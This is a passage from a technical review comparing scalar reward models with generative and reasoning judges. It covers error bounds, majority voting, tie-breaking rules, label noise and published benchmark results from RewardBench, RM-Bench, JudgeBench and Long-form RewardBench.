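error after reasoning ≤ oracle-trajectory risk + trajectory-mismatch risk

The oracle-trajectory risk is the error the model would make on the last question if every earlier step were correct. It is small when that question resembles the training data. The trajectory-mismatch risk is the difference between the model's final answer after its own steps and its final answer after the correct steps.

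Zhang, Dong and colleagues prove that the mismatch can be arbitrarily large even if the model is almost exactly right on every individual question. To rule this out, small changes must have limited effects in three places: the model's answers, the rule that generates the next question, and the measure of error. Let φ be the most an answer can change per unit of change in its question, and δ the same limit for the rule that generates questions. If φ is at least 1 or δ is at most 1, the bound on the mismatch over K steps grows with the factor

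1 + φδ + (φδ)² + … + (φδ)^(K−2)

With ten steps and δ = 1, this factor is about 2 for φ = 0.5, 9 for φ = 1 and 75 for φ = 1.5. Outside those conditions, errors can grow exponentially even when φδ is below 1.

A judge that solves a maths problem first and then compares both answers with its own solution can reject the right answer if that solution is wrong. Errors in reasoning are a particular risk when the two answers are close in quality, because a small change in the assessment can reverse the verdict. In theory, reasoning should help on tasks that break into steps the judge already does well.

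The theory assumes a fixed number of steps and no randomness, and it was not developed for judges. It also covers only questions that can be broken into steps that, if all answered correctly, give the correct final answer. Multiplication can be broken down this way, but predicting which of two poems people will prefer may not be.

### Voting on several verdicts

Majority voting can reduce the effect of an occasional slip in the reasoning. Suppose each verdict on a particular pair is correct with probability p, independently of the others. The majority of five verdicts is then correct with probability

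10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

For p = 0.7, the three terms are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168, which add up to about 84%. For p = 0.4, they are 0.230, 0.077 and 0.010, or about 32%. Voting therefore makes the judge's more likely verdict even more likely.

| Items in the test | One verdict | Majority of five | Unlimited votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 70% | 70% | 84% | 100% |
| All at 40% | 40% | 32% | 0% |
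| Half at 70%, half at 40% | 55% | 58% | 50% |

On the mixed test, five votes raise accuracy slightly, but unlimited votes would lower it below that of a single verdict. A judge's average accuracy therefore isn't enough to predict the effect of voting. Five votes raise a judge's accuracy from 70% to 84% if it has a 70% chance of being right on every item, but they change nothing if it is always right on 70% of the items and always wrong on the rest.

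Voting over several sampled judgments should help most where errors vary from sample to sample, such as slips in arithmetic. It should hurt where the judge consistently holds a misconception or prefers something that people dislike. A judge that answers without reasoning gains nothing from voting, because one pass already gives the probability of each verdict.

### Narrower scores

A judge that marks answers from 1 to 9 assigns a probability to every mark. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compare two ways of turning these probabilities into a score. One takes the most likely mark, and the other takes the mean, with each mark weighted by its probability. In this invented example, the two methods disagree:

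| Answer | Probability of 6 | Probability of 7 | Probability of 8 | Most likely mark | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 60% | 30% | 7 | 7.2 |
| B | 30% | 60% | 10% | 7 | 6.8 |

The most likely mark gives a tie, while the mean puts A ahead. Suppose the judge writes its reasoning first and concludes that both answers are good but have small omissions. If it then puts all its probability on 7 for each answer, both means are 7.0 and A is no longer ahead. Wang and colleagues call this sharpening and measured a smaller spread after reasoning in GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B.

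The mean seems to carry useful information. Without reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B gave both answers the same most likely mark on 35% of RewardBench pairs, and on those pairs the better answer had the higher mean 69% of the time. For GPT-4o, the figures were 17% and 72%.

How much a judge loses by giving a single mark depends on whether its reasoning varies between runs. Suppose each run ends in one mark, but the marks over many runs follow the probabilities in the table. With one run per answer, the judge ranks A higher 45% of the time, ties the answers 42% of the time and ranks B higher 13% of the time. If it averages 32 runs per answer, it ranks A higher more than 99% of the time. Averaging over reasoning, as Bradley–Terry Policy Optimization does in its definition of the score, can therefore recover the difference between A and B, unless every run gives both answers a 7.

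Narrowing the spread of possible scores should matter most when a judge scores answers separately and the answers differ only slightly, as they often do in matters of taste. Narrowing may be useful when a question has one correct answer, because much of the initial spread is then uncertainty that a calculation can resolve. A pairwise judge that names a winner avoids ties but can still lose information about how close the choice was.

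### Irrelevant criteria

A judge that lists criteria before deciding may include some that people don't care about. Suppose readers choose between two jokes only by how funny they are, and would give joke A 8 out of 10 and joke B 6. A judge gives the same marks for humor but also scores clarity and completeness, giving A 7 and B 9 on each. If the three criteria have equal weight, B wins by 8.0 to 7.3. This verdict is wrong even if every mark is fair, because clarity and completeness should have no weight here. A scalar model doesn't have to name its criteria, so it can learn the weights from people's choices, though it can also learn to reward length or formatting.

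The evidence for this mechanism is indirect. Zhou and colleagues found that more complex criteria for helpfulness tended to lower the accuracy of generative judges. They suggest that the criteria made the task harder or that no universal standard of helpfulness exists. But the criteria came from the researchers' prompts, so the result doesn't show how often judges introduce irrelevant criteria themselves. If they do, the harm should be greatest where people choose by overall impression and small where correctness determines which response is better.

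### Noisy labels

Even a perfect judge loses marks when a benchmark's labels are wrong. Let a be the share of pairs on which a judge picks the truly better answer, and q the share on which the label does. If their errors are independent, the judge matches the label when both are right or both are wrong:

measured accuracy = a × q + (1 − a) × (1 − q)

If a fraction q of the preference labels are correct, a perfect judge scores q, the maximum. With q = 0.75, a judge with a true accuracy of 80% scores 65% and one with 90% scores 70%, so label noise halves the measured improvement from 10 points to 5. On maths problems with perfect labels, the measured improvement would be the full 10 points. A benchmark could therefore show a larger gain from reasoning in maths than in chat even if the true gains were equal.

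The ceiling is hard to measure. Zhou and colleagues put typical agreement between people on preference labels at 70–80%. In their sample of RewardBench pairs, annotators matched the labels on 74.8% of helpfulness pairs and 72.4% of Chat Hard pairs. These figures may understate the ceiling, because annotators make mistakes too. If annotators and labels are equally reliable and err independently, 75% agreement means that each is right about 85% of the time, so a perfect judge would match about 85% of the labels.

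A judge can also score above the estimated ceiling if the estimate is too low or if the judge's errors match those in the labels, as the errors of a model closely related to GPT-4 might on RMB.

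## What published benchmark scores show by task

If the theory is right, reasoning should help most on questions that can be broken into checkable steps, such as maths and code, and least where people choose by overall impression. Published score tables are the easiest way to check this because they cover many models and kinds of task. However, this evidence is observational, because the models that reason also differ from the others in other ways.

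### Four benchmarks, category by category

*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects scores for dozens of models on RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. Malik and colleagues give category scores for RewardBench 2. The table below compares two strong scalar models with a reasoning judge. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B has the highest RewardBench score in Wu and colleagues' collection, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B belongs to a family of scalar models from 2025. The reasoning judge is F/S-RM-8B, which Wu and colleagues trained. It can judge with or without reasoning, and the table gives its scores in "slow" mode, where it always reasons first. For RewardBench 2, the last column instead gives scores for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also reasons before it answers.

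| Benchmark | Category | INF-ORM 70B (scalar) | Skywork-Reward-V2 8B (scalar) | Reasoning judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Chat | 96.6 | – | 94.4 |
| | Chat Hard | 91.0 | – | 85.0 |
| | Safety | 93.6 | – | 89.5 |
| | Reasoning | 99.1 | – | 94.8 |
| | Overall | 95.1 | 93.7 | 90.9 |
| RewardBench 2 | Factuality | 74.1 | 79.9 | 75.5 |
| | Precise Instruction Following | 41.9 | 50.0 | 61.9 |
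| | Math | 69.9 | 77.0 | 89.8 |
| | Safety | 96.4 | 94.0 | 88.1 |
| | Focus | 90.3 | 96.4 | 80.5 |
| | Ties | 86.2 | 72.9 | 81.1 |
| | Overall | 76.5 | 78.4 | 79.5 |
| RM-Bench | Chat | 66.3 | – | 83.9 |
| | Math | 65.6 | – | 89.4 |
| | Code | 56.8 | – | 75.8 |
| | Safety | 94.8 | – | 94.5 |
| | Overall | 70.9 | 82.6 | 85.9 |
| JudgeBench | Knowledge | – | – | 61.9 |
| | Reasoning | – | – | 77.6 |
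| | Math | – | – | 82.1 |
| | Coding | – | – | 81.0 |
| | Overall | 70.2 | 73.4 | 72.4 |

F/S-RM's overall scores on RewardBench and RM-Bench are lower here than the 91.9 and 88.2 that Wu and colleagues list. They average their own model's scores over all items, but INF-ORM's over the categories. This favors F/S-RM on RM-Bench, because its two best categories there, maths and safety, are also the largest. Weighting the categories equally on those two benchmarks lowers F/S-RM's mean over the three benchmarks from 84.2 to 83.1, about level with the Skywork model's 83.2.

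The advantage of reasoning is clearest in maths, where Gemini 2.5 Pro beats the better scalar model by 12.8 points on RewardBench 2 and F/S-RM beats INF-ORM by 23.8 points on RM-Bench. F/S-RM also leads INF-ORM by 19 points on code in RM-Bench. Gemini is ahead on precise instructions too, such as a request to end every sentence with an emoji. The scalar models do better on Focus, which tests whether an answer addresses the question, and on Chat Hard. They also match or beat the judges on safety, but Malik and colleagues note that the companies' content filters may have blocked some of the requests, which could explain part of Gemini's deficit.

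RewardBench's Reasoning category doesn't fit the pattern. INF-ORM scores 99.1% there but only 65.6% on RM-Bench's maths problems. Wu and colleagues point out that the preferred maths answer in RewardBench often puts its result in a LaTeX box, while the rejected one puts it after the words "# Answer", so a model can learn to tell them apart without checking any maths.

The 17.6-point gap on RM-Bench's chat task is also unexpected, because the theory predicts little benefit there. Style may explain much of it. On RM-Bench's hard comparisons, where the wrong answer is more elaborate, INF-ORM scores 44.8%, below chance, and F/S-RM scores 87.4%. On the easy comparisons, where style favors the right answer, INF-ORM scores 91.8% and F/S-RM 89.5%. BR-RM-Qwen-14B, another reasoning judge in Wu and colleagues' collection, scores 92.0% on the easy comparisons, so the best scalar model has no real lead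 there. This undercuts the first half of Wu and colleagues' conclusion that scalar models are better on easy cases and judges on hard ones. If the main problem is a bias toward elaborate answers, better training data might fix it without reasoning.

JudgeBench provides less evidence about individual tasks, since Wu and colleagues give no category scores for scalar models. The overall scores are also hard to compare. OpenAI's o3-mini at its highest reasoning effort has 86.2% when the four category scores are averaged equally, but 80.8% when they are weighted by the number of questions. The same weighting lowers DeepSeek-R1 from 78.8% to 73.2%, about the same as Skywork's scalar model. F/S-RM's score may come from an easier scoring rule. Its paper reports 700 JudgeBench judgments for 350 pairs, which suggests that each order of the answers was scored separately. Guessing would then score 50%,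 compared with 25% under Tan and colleagues' rule.

The scores for o3-mini at different effort levels suggest that the benefit of longer reasoning depends on the task. From low to high effort, the model gained 20.4 points on reasoning questions and 16.7 on coding, but only 4.5 on knowledge and 4.1 on maths. The gain on knowledge may be small because longer reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned. On maths, the model may have had less room to improve, since it already scored 83.4% at low effort.

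### Skywork-Reward-V2

Skywork-Reward-V2 is the best evidence that a scalar model can nearly match reasoning judges. Its 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 version scores 93.7% on RewardBench, 82.6% on RM-Bench and 73.4% on JudgeBench. The reasoning judges F/S-RM-8B and BR-RM-Qwen-8B are also based on Qwen3, so these three models differ less than most. The scalar model scores almost three points higher than both judges on RewardBench and two to three points lower on RM-Bench.

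According to Wu and colleagues, Skywork's developers used 20 million preference annotations, which people helped to curate, while F/S-RM needed only 20,000 examples. Reasoning may therefore reduce the amount of preference data a reward model needs. But both teams started from Qwen3, which could already reason. A generative reward model can use that ability directly, so the 20,000 examples don't represent all the training that F/S-RM relies on.

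On RewardBench 2, the family's Llama-3.1-8B version, a scalar model, ranks first in Malik and colleagues' table with 84.1%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5%. It leads Gemini by at least eight points on Focus (98.4%), Safety (96.7%) and Factuality (84.6%). It is far behind only on maths, where it scores 77.6% and Gemini scores 89.8%.

The same model's results weaken the case for reasoning on precise instructions. It scores 66.3% in this category, compared with 61.9% for Gemini and 50.0% for its Qwen3 sibling. The category has only 160 items, so its lead over Gemini is about seven items.

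### Generative models on RMB

Generative models led more broadly in an older table, Zhou and colleagues' 2024 ranking of 19 reward models on RMB. GPT-4o came first with 73.8% and Alibaba's Qwen2-72B second with 72.3%. The best scalar model, Starling-RM-34B, scored 71.2%. On pairs that tested helpfulness, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 83.8%, compared with 81.8% for the best scalar model, the much smaller Eurus-RM-7B.

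Reasoning probably contributed little to this lead. Asking judges to reason step by step substantially improved an 8-billion-parameter model but had no significant effect on larger ones. Judges' accuracy depended more on their general ability, with a correlation of 0.64 between their RMB results and their Chatbot Arena rankings. GPT-4o may also have benefited from labels produced by GPT-4 Turbo.

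The generative models lost more accuracy than the scalar models when the task changed from pairs to RMB's one-winner lists. Gemini 1.5 Pro's harmlessness accuracy fell from 66.1% on pairs to 29.9% on lists. Zhou and colleagues report that some generative models gave neutral verdicts on harmful material because of their safety policies, and a single neutral verdict is enough to fail a list. They also suggest that models trained as critics lose less accuracy on lists. But their table gives each of Skywork's two critics the same harmlessness score on lists as on pairs (61.4% for one and 57.8% for the other), which may be a copying error.

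### Long-form RewardBench

All these benchmarks consist mainly of fairly short answers. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 reward models on answers that average about 3,000 tokens. The prompts came from existing datasets and cover five subtasks: question answering, answers based on retrieved documents, chat, writing, and maths reasoning. More than 15 language models wrote the answers. The paper reports 1,816 items, but its subtask counts add up to about 1,584, and most models' overall scores can be reproduced with the smaller number.

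Language models supplied the labels for every subtask except maths. GPT-4o wrote weighted criteria for each prompt and scored the answers against them. The researchers then picked one answer and three with lower scores, and kept the set only if Gemini 2.5 Pro also preferred the higher-scoring answer to each of the other three. A reward model must pick that answer out of the four. The maths labels come from checking the final answer. The researchers couldn't find three wrong solutions for every right one, so they used pairs for maths.

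These labels seem to depend heavily on the labelling procedure. When GPT-4o was later tested as a judge, its choice matched the label only 46.5% to 59.6% of the time on the four subtasks it had helped to label. Length may matter too, since the preferred answers are on average 33% to 55% longer than the rejected ones on those subtasks, but only 5% longer on maths. Huang and colleagues argue that longer answers often contain more useful information, but a scalar model that just favoured length would still do well on everything except maths.

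They conclude that scalar models, which they call classifiers, perform better overall, but their main table doesn't clearly show this. Its 16 scalar models average 70.2% and its six generative models 70.3%, and each kind takes three of the top six places. The scalar models do perform better for their size. A Skywork-Reward-V2 model with 3 billion parameters is first with 74.9%, just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with 74.6%.

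The paper's second conclusion is that generative models are better on the reasoning subtask, where they reach "over 90% accuracy" and most scalar models stay around 70%. But only Gemini 2.5 Flash passes 90%, with 90.2%. Claude Opus 4 is the next-best generative model at 80.1%, and GPT-4.1 scores 78.4%, slightly below the 3-billion-parameter Skywork model's 78.7%. The Skywork score also conflicts with the paper's explanation that classifiers are inherently limited to about 70% because they don't write out their reasoning.

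On average, the generative models still score higher on maths, with a mean of 77.6%, or 75.1% without Gemini, compared with 70.3% for the scalar models. The Skywork score may contain an error, because the model's subtask scores imply an overall result of 75.5% rather than the listed 74.9%. Without Skywork, the best scalar model scores 72.9%, and five of the six generative models beat that, two of them by less than a point. Gemini 2.5 Flash reasons at length by default and GPT-4.1 does not, so the results may show an advantage of extended reasoning rather than of generative models in general.

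Maths scores are also not comparable with the others, because maths uses pairs of answers while chat and writing use sets of four. Random guessing is right 50% of the time on a pair and 25% on a set of four. A judge with an independent 70% chance of ranking the right answer above each wrong one would pick the right answer out of four only 34% of the time. The scalar models' 70% on maths is therefore a much weaker result than a similar score on chat or writing.

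### Ties and invalid outputs

The generative models' scores so far come from a prompt that shows all the answers together and asks for the best one. Huang and colleagues also had the models rate each answer separately, as a scalar model does, and accuracy dropped sharply.

| Judge | Overall, choosing the best | Overall, marking separately | Maths, choosing the best | Maths, marking separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
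| GPT-4.1 | 74.6% | 53.1% | 78.4% | 62.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 74.4% | 58.9% | 80.1% | 66.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.6% | 40.8% | 90.2% | 64.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69.2% | 36.7% | 73.4% | 55.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.0% | 29.2% | 70.3% | 54.6% |
| GPT-4o | 60.9% | 41.1% | 73.1% | 64.0% |

Ties are the main reason generative judges score poorly when they mark each answer separately. A judge that gives whole-number marks has only a few values to choose from, and good answers tend to get the same one or two. Huang and colleagues count an item as wrong if any rejected answer gets the same mark as the preferred one. On answers based on retrieved documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 6.8% this way, far below the 25% it would get by guessing, but 69.4% when it could see all the answers. A scalar model's scores have many decimal places, so it almost never gives two answers the same score.

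The rule for ties can affect a benchmark score as much as the choice of judge. Suppose a judge always gives the right answer 8 out of 10, and each of three wrong answers has a 20% chance of also getting 8 and otherwise gets less. This judge never scores a wrong answer above the right one, but it avoids all ties only 0.8³ of the time, so it scores 51% under Huang and colleagues' rule, which gives no credit for ties. It scores 74% under Malik and colleagues' rule, which splits the credit between tied answers. Averaging the possible marks, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, as Wang and colleagues do, would break many of the ties.

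Generative models also lose their advantage on maths when they mark each answer separately. Their scores fall to between 54.6% and 66.4%, while the scalar models score between 65.3% and 78.7%. Ties exaggerate the fall, but each maths item has only one wrong answer that can tie with the correct one. The generative models may also do worse because they can't compare the two solutions to find where they diverge. Claude Opus 4's overall score of 58.9% for separate marking is doubtful, because its subtask scores imply 73.4%. That would make it almost as accurate as when it chooses the best answer.

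Smaller judges often fail to give a valid verdict. Huang and colleagues tested three open models that their developers had fine-tuned for judging, mostly on pairs. When asked to choose among four answers, Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B gave no valid verdict on 68.8% of items and scored 25.1%. If that score counts invalid outputs as errors, about 80% of its valid verdicts were right. RISE-Judge-Qwen2.5-32B gave no valid verdict on 23.3% of items, and Selene-1-Mini-Llama-3.1-8B on 7.9%. When the models scored each answer separately, the invalid share ranged from 46.7% to 73.9%. These benchmark scores therefore reflect how well a judge handles an unfamiliar format as well as how well it judges.

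### Planted errors and training length

Huang and colleagues also tested whether reward models notice a single flaw in a long answer. They took 100 prompts from outside the maths subtask and had Gemini 2.5 write answers of eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They then inserted a false statement or a harmful phrase into one copy of an answer, and a similar but correct or harmless passage at the same place in another copy. The number of insertions rose from one for a 1,000-token answer to eight for an 8,000-token answer. This produced 7,200 pairs, which is consistent with one pair for each insertion point and kind of error.

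They ran this test on one model of each kind. GPT-4o's accuracy fell as the answers got longer, and it missed errors in the middle more often than errors near the beginning or end. The scalar model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, was less affected by length but was best at finding errors near the end. Huang and colleagues suggest that scalar models learn to focus on the later part of their input because the two inputs in each training pair share a prompt and differ only after it. Another possible reason is that a scalar head usually computes its score from the last token.

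The test included only one model of each kind, so it can't show that scalar and generative models generally have these tendencies. If GPT-4o received both answers in one prompt, its input was also up to 16,000 tokens long, twice the scalar model's maximum for each score.

In the paper's last experiment, the researchers fine-tuned scalar and generative models on the same data. They created 30,000 preference pairs with much the same procedure as the benchmark, divided them into four groups by answer length, and trained both kinds of model on each group. The scalar models' accuracy on the benchmark hardly changed with the length of the training answers, while the generative models did better after training on longer ones. The generative models' accuracy also depended more on the base model, and those built on Qwen scored well above those built on Llama.

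Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that classifiers generalize better. The result shows less than that, because a model can be equally mediocre at every training length. They describe the training data as preference pairs and don't mention written reasoning, so the generative models may have judged directly, without reasoning first. The training labels also came from the same procedure as most of the test labels, so the experiment doesn't show how well either kind of model would predict people's own preferences.

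### What else varies between models

Base model, training data and size can each change a score by as much as the gaps in these tables. Malik and colleagues trained 120 scalar reward models, which write no reasoning, to measure these effects. With the same training data, a model built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 71.6% on RewardBench 2's maths questions and one built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 61.7%. This 9.9-point difference is not much smaller than the 12.2-point gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the best Skywork model.

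Changing the training data had an even larger effect on other tasks. With the same Llama base model, training on Skywork's preference data gave a Focus score of 92.3%, while training on data from Tulu, an open family of language models, gave 76.2%. On Factuality, Tulu's data gave the higher score, 75.4% compared with 62.5%. The scalar models' lead over Gemini on Focus could therefore come from their training data rather than the absence of reasoning. Model size mattered less in this comparison. When trained on both datasets, the 70-billion-parameter Llama averaged 76.1% and the 8-billion-parameter one averaged 72.8%.

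A reward model's base model can also affect which answers it ranks highly. Malik and colleagues compared how reward models ranked eight language models' answers to 977 prompts, and found that they ranked answers from their own base model or its relatives slightly higher. A benchmark with many answers from one family could give reward models built on that family an advantage.

Contamination is harder to measure. Malik and colleagues found that scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 agreed less closely for other developers' models than for the ones they had trained themselves. They see this as a possible sign that developers had optimized for the older benchmark. Such optimization could inflate the RewardBench scores of both scalar and generative models.

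The prompt also varies, but only for the generative models. Malik and colleagues asked each one both to choose the best response and to score each response, then reported the better result. In Huang and colleagues' tests, switching between these two methods changed Gemini 2.5 Flash's maths score by 25 points, about twice the gap in maths between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the best Skywork model on RewardBench 2.

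## Experiments that train both kinds on the same data

Published reward models differ in more than their method. To isolate the method's effect, researchers can train a scalar model and a reasoning judge on the same labelled answers, preferably starting from the same base model. Four studies from 2024 and 2025 did this or came close, as did Huang and colleagues' experiment with long answers and Feng and colleagues' tests of Bradley–Terry Policy Optimization. The training is never quite identical, because a reasoning judge also has to learn what reasoning to write.

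### Picking out correct solutions

In *Generative Verifiers*, the oldest of the four studies, Zhang and colleagues trained scalar models, direct judges and reasoning judges from Google's Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. All three kinds learned from the same solutions, labelled correct or incorrect. The main measure was best-of-N accuracy, the share of problems for which the top-ranked solution is correct.

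Two of the tasks were string puzzles, for which a program can write flawless reasoning. One was to put a list of words in alphabetical order. The program checks the wrong answer "apple, courage, cell" by spelling out each word, comparing neighbouring words and finding that "c o u r a g e" and "c e l l" are in the wrong order. The training lists had two to four words and the test lists had five or six. For the grade-school problems in GSM8K, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote both the solutions and the checks, and it was given a correct solution when writing the checks.

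With reasoning judges, best-of-N accuracy reached 45.3% on the string puzzles, 93.4% on GSM8K and 44.6% on MATH, a set of competition problems. The paper's abstract sets these figures against 5%, 73% and 28%. Those lower figures are the accuracy of a single attempt with no verifier, so the differences include the benefit of having any verifier at all. Results on maths questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, show how large that benefit can be:

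| MMLU maths subject | One attempt, no verifier | Best-of-N, scalar model | Best-of-N, reasoning judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High school | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

The abstract reports the last row as a rise from 37.9% to 53.5%. Of those 15.6 points, a scalar model accounts for 12.1 and reasoning for the other 3.5.

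Zhang and colleagues searched more training settings for the scalar models than for the reasoning judges, but the judges had other advantages. They were trained to solve problems as well as check solutions, which made them better at checking, and each of their scores was an average of 32 verdicts. Their training text also contained hints from correct solutions. When Gemini wrote that text without seeing a correct solution, the 7-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 91.7% to 87.8%.

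The direct judges were also trained to solve problems, yet they only matched or slightly outperformed the scalar models. In this study, most of the gain therefore came from the written reasoning and the voting over it, and very little from replacing a number with a "Yes" token. Voting was not always necessary, since a single reasoned verdict beat the scalar model on college maths.

These results come from an early stage of the field. Gemini 1.0 Pro got about a quarter of grade-school problems wrong on a single attempt, and neither it nor Gemma had the long-reasoning training that later base models received.

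### Outcome and process reward models

*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 14 subject areas, including law, history, health and engineering. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote about 84,000 solutions to 5,750 training questions. Every reward model in the main experiment started from the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

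The study compares scalar and generative versions of two types of reward model. An outcome reward model judges a solution as a whole and is trained only on whether the final answer was correct. A process reward model judges each step and is trained on step labels, supplied here by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Both generative versions write reasoning. The table shows the share of 2,063 test questions answered correctly when each version chose among solutions by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was right 50.3% of the time on a single attempt.

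| Method of selection | How it works | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar outcome model | One number for the whole solution | 61.5% | 65.4% |
| Scalar process model | One number per step, of which the lowest counts | 61.5% | 65.6% |
| Generative outcome model | A written check of the whole solution, then the probability of "Yes", averaged over 10 checks | 63.9% | 70.0% |
| Generative process model | A written verdict on each step up to the first error, then the probability of "Yes", averaged over 10 checks | 59.1% | 64.3% |
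| Most common answer | No reward model | 54.2% | 57.2% |
| Perfect selection | Correct whenever any solution is correct | 71.6% | 86.1% |

The generative outcome model beat its scalar counterpart by 4.6 points at best-of-16. With only eight solutions to choose from, it scored 67.8%, higher than either scalar model scored with 16. But the generative process model did worse than both scalar models, so writing out reasoning was not enough to give a model an advantage.

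Lee and colleagues report gains for the generative outcome model in all 14 subject areas, and no area where it fell notably behind another variant. The overall ranking was similar with solutions from four other language models and with two other base models. It differed in a separate experiment on maths alone, where people had labelled the training steps. There the scalar process model beat the scalar outcome model. Both generative models beat both scalar ones, and the generative outcome model was slightly ahead of the generative process model.

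Every question in these tests has one correct option, even in law and philosophy. The results are evidence that reasoning before judging helps in fields of knowledge beyond maths, but not that it helps with matters of preference.

Lee and colleagues offer several explanations for the weakness of step-by-step judging. The simplest is that a long solution gives a process model more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly rejects 3% of sound steps, independently of one another, a correct solution with 5 steps passes 86% of the time and one with 20 steps passes only 54% of the time. The paper states this more generally, for the expected squared error in the logarithm of the score:

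scalar process model: error ≥ (σ² − 2kρ) × T

generative process model: error ≥ (σ² + τ² − 2kρ) × T

T is the number of steps, σ² is the minimum average error variance per step, and τ² is the extra noise from sampling a written verdict. The term 2kρ accounts for errors within k steps of each other partly cancelling, where ρ limits how strongly any two can cancel. If σ² is larger than 2kρ, both bounds grow in proportion to T.

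For outcome models, the corresponding theorem gives an upper limit that doesn't depend on solution length. But it assumes that the variance of the models' errors has such a limit, which is most of the conclusion. The experiments give better support, because both process models lost more accuracy than the outcome models as solutions got longer.

A second problem is that process models treat everything after the first wrong step as wrong. Some solutions contain a mistake that is later corrected, and reach the right answer. These made up 15.3% of the solutions in ProcessBench, a maths test with steps labelled by people, and the process models judged them particularly badly. Larger process models did worse on them than smaller ones. Treating the later steps as wrong lowers accuracy when only the final answer counts, but a teacher grading the working might want the error marked.

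The third explanation is that filtering favored short solutions in the generative process model's training data. QwQ-32B wrote the reasoning for both generative variants, and a filter kept only the examples whose verdicts matched the labels. The outcome model's examples needed only one matching verdict, while the process model's needed every verdict up to the first error to match, which is less likely in a long solution. The filter left about 172,000 examples for the outcome model and 94,000 for the process model, and the process model's examples were much shorter than the test solutions. In subjects where this difference in length was larger, the generative process model tended to improve less over choosing the most common answer (a correlation of −0.63).

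The evidence for this last explanation is incomplete. The researchers relaxed the filter and, separately, had Gemini 2.0 Flash relabel the steps. More examples passed the filter, but the length mismatch hardly shrank and accuracy didn't improve, so neither change tested the effect of training on solutions of the right length. In the abstract, the researchers also blame noisy step labels. Yet when they added random errors to the labels in maths, the scalar process model got much worse, while the generative one was fairly robust.

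### Familiar and unfamiliar data

The studies so far compare the models mainly on how well they pick correct solutions. In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan and colleagues asked whether reasoning matters more when the test data differ from the training data. They trained each model from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one of two datasets: UltraFeedback, which has about 61,000 pairs on general instructions labelled by GPT-4, or UltraInteract, which covers maths, code and logic. They then tested each model on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on RewardBench, which was out-of-distribution for both.

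The reasoning judge in the table was trained with DPO on its own correct and incorrect chains. The generative models' scores come from majority votes over 32 samples.

| Model | UltraFeedback, held-out pairs | RewardBench after UltraFeedback | UltraInteract, held-out pairs | RewardBench Reasoning after UltraInteract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry scalar model | 73–74% | below 78.9% | about 94% | below 50% |
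| Direct judge | 73–74% | 78.9% | about 94% | 70.8% |
| Reasoning judge | 73.9% | 81.9% | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Untrained Llama, with reasoning | 67.8% | 75.2% or 77.8% | 68.8% | 76.6% |

(The paper gives two figures for the untrained model on RewardBench.)

Reasoning did not improve accuracy on data similar to the training data. The three trained models tied on UltraFeedback, and the reasoning judge was about four points behind on UltraInteract. The paper's abstract calls the accuracies comparable, which understates the gap on UltraInteract.

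The order reversed on unfamiliar data, and the reversal was largest after training on UltraInteract. The Bradley–Terry model scored below 50% on RewardBench's Reasoning category, even though it had trained on reasoning problems. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the model had probably learned a feature that favoured the worse answers in the new data, plausibly one related to the formatting differences in RewardBench's maths pairs. The reasoning judge's training also carried over imperfectly to other kinds of question in the rest of RewardBench, where it scored 75.0%, three points below the untrained Llama.

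After training on UltraFeedback, the reasoning judge's advantage was smaller and came mostly from a different category, Safety. Mahan and colleagues found the direct judge and the reasoning judge about equal on Chat, Chat Hard and Reasoning, although the theory would have predicted the largest gain in Reasoning. On Safety, the reasoning judge scored 91.0%, while the best model without reasoning scored 81.8%. Safety makes up about a quarter of the overall score, so the reasoning judge's lead of at least 9.2 points over the direct judge in this category accounts for at least 2.3 points of its 3.0-point overall lead.

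Mahan and colleagues report that voting added 3.8 points on RewardBench after training on UltraFeedback. If that figure applies to the reasoning judge in the table, the judge would score about 78.1% with a single verdict, slightly less than the direct judge. After training on UltraInteract, voting added 4.9 points, too little to explain the reasoning judge's 16.4-point lead.

One example shows what a judge can gain from this training. A user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. One answer is "Dolphin and shark" and the other lists sharks, whales and dolphins. The untrained Llama preferred the longer list for its detail. The trained judge noted that the user had asked for two and chose the shorter answer.

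How a judge learned to reason affected the result as much as the reasoning did. A judge trained only on its own correct reasoning chains, without DPO, scored 67.4% on UltraFeedback, no better than the untrained model. Another judge, trained on explanations that a model had written after seeing the correct verdict, matched the DPO judge on data similar to its training data but scored below the untrained model on RewardBench. Mahan and colleagues suspect that those explanations were too unlike what the judge would write itself, so it reasoned differently on new tasks.

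Other runs started with reasoning from stronger models. When that reasoning came from Llama-3.1-70B, accuracy on RewardBench fell from 77.1% to 63.4% over three rounds of training, which the paper describes as "somewhat worse generalization". When it came from GPT-4, accuracy started at 69.6% and rose to 78.3% as the judge went on to train on its own reasoning.

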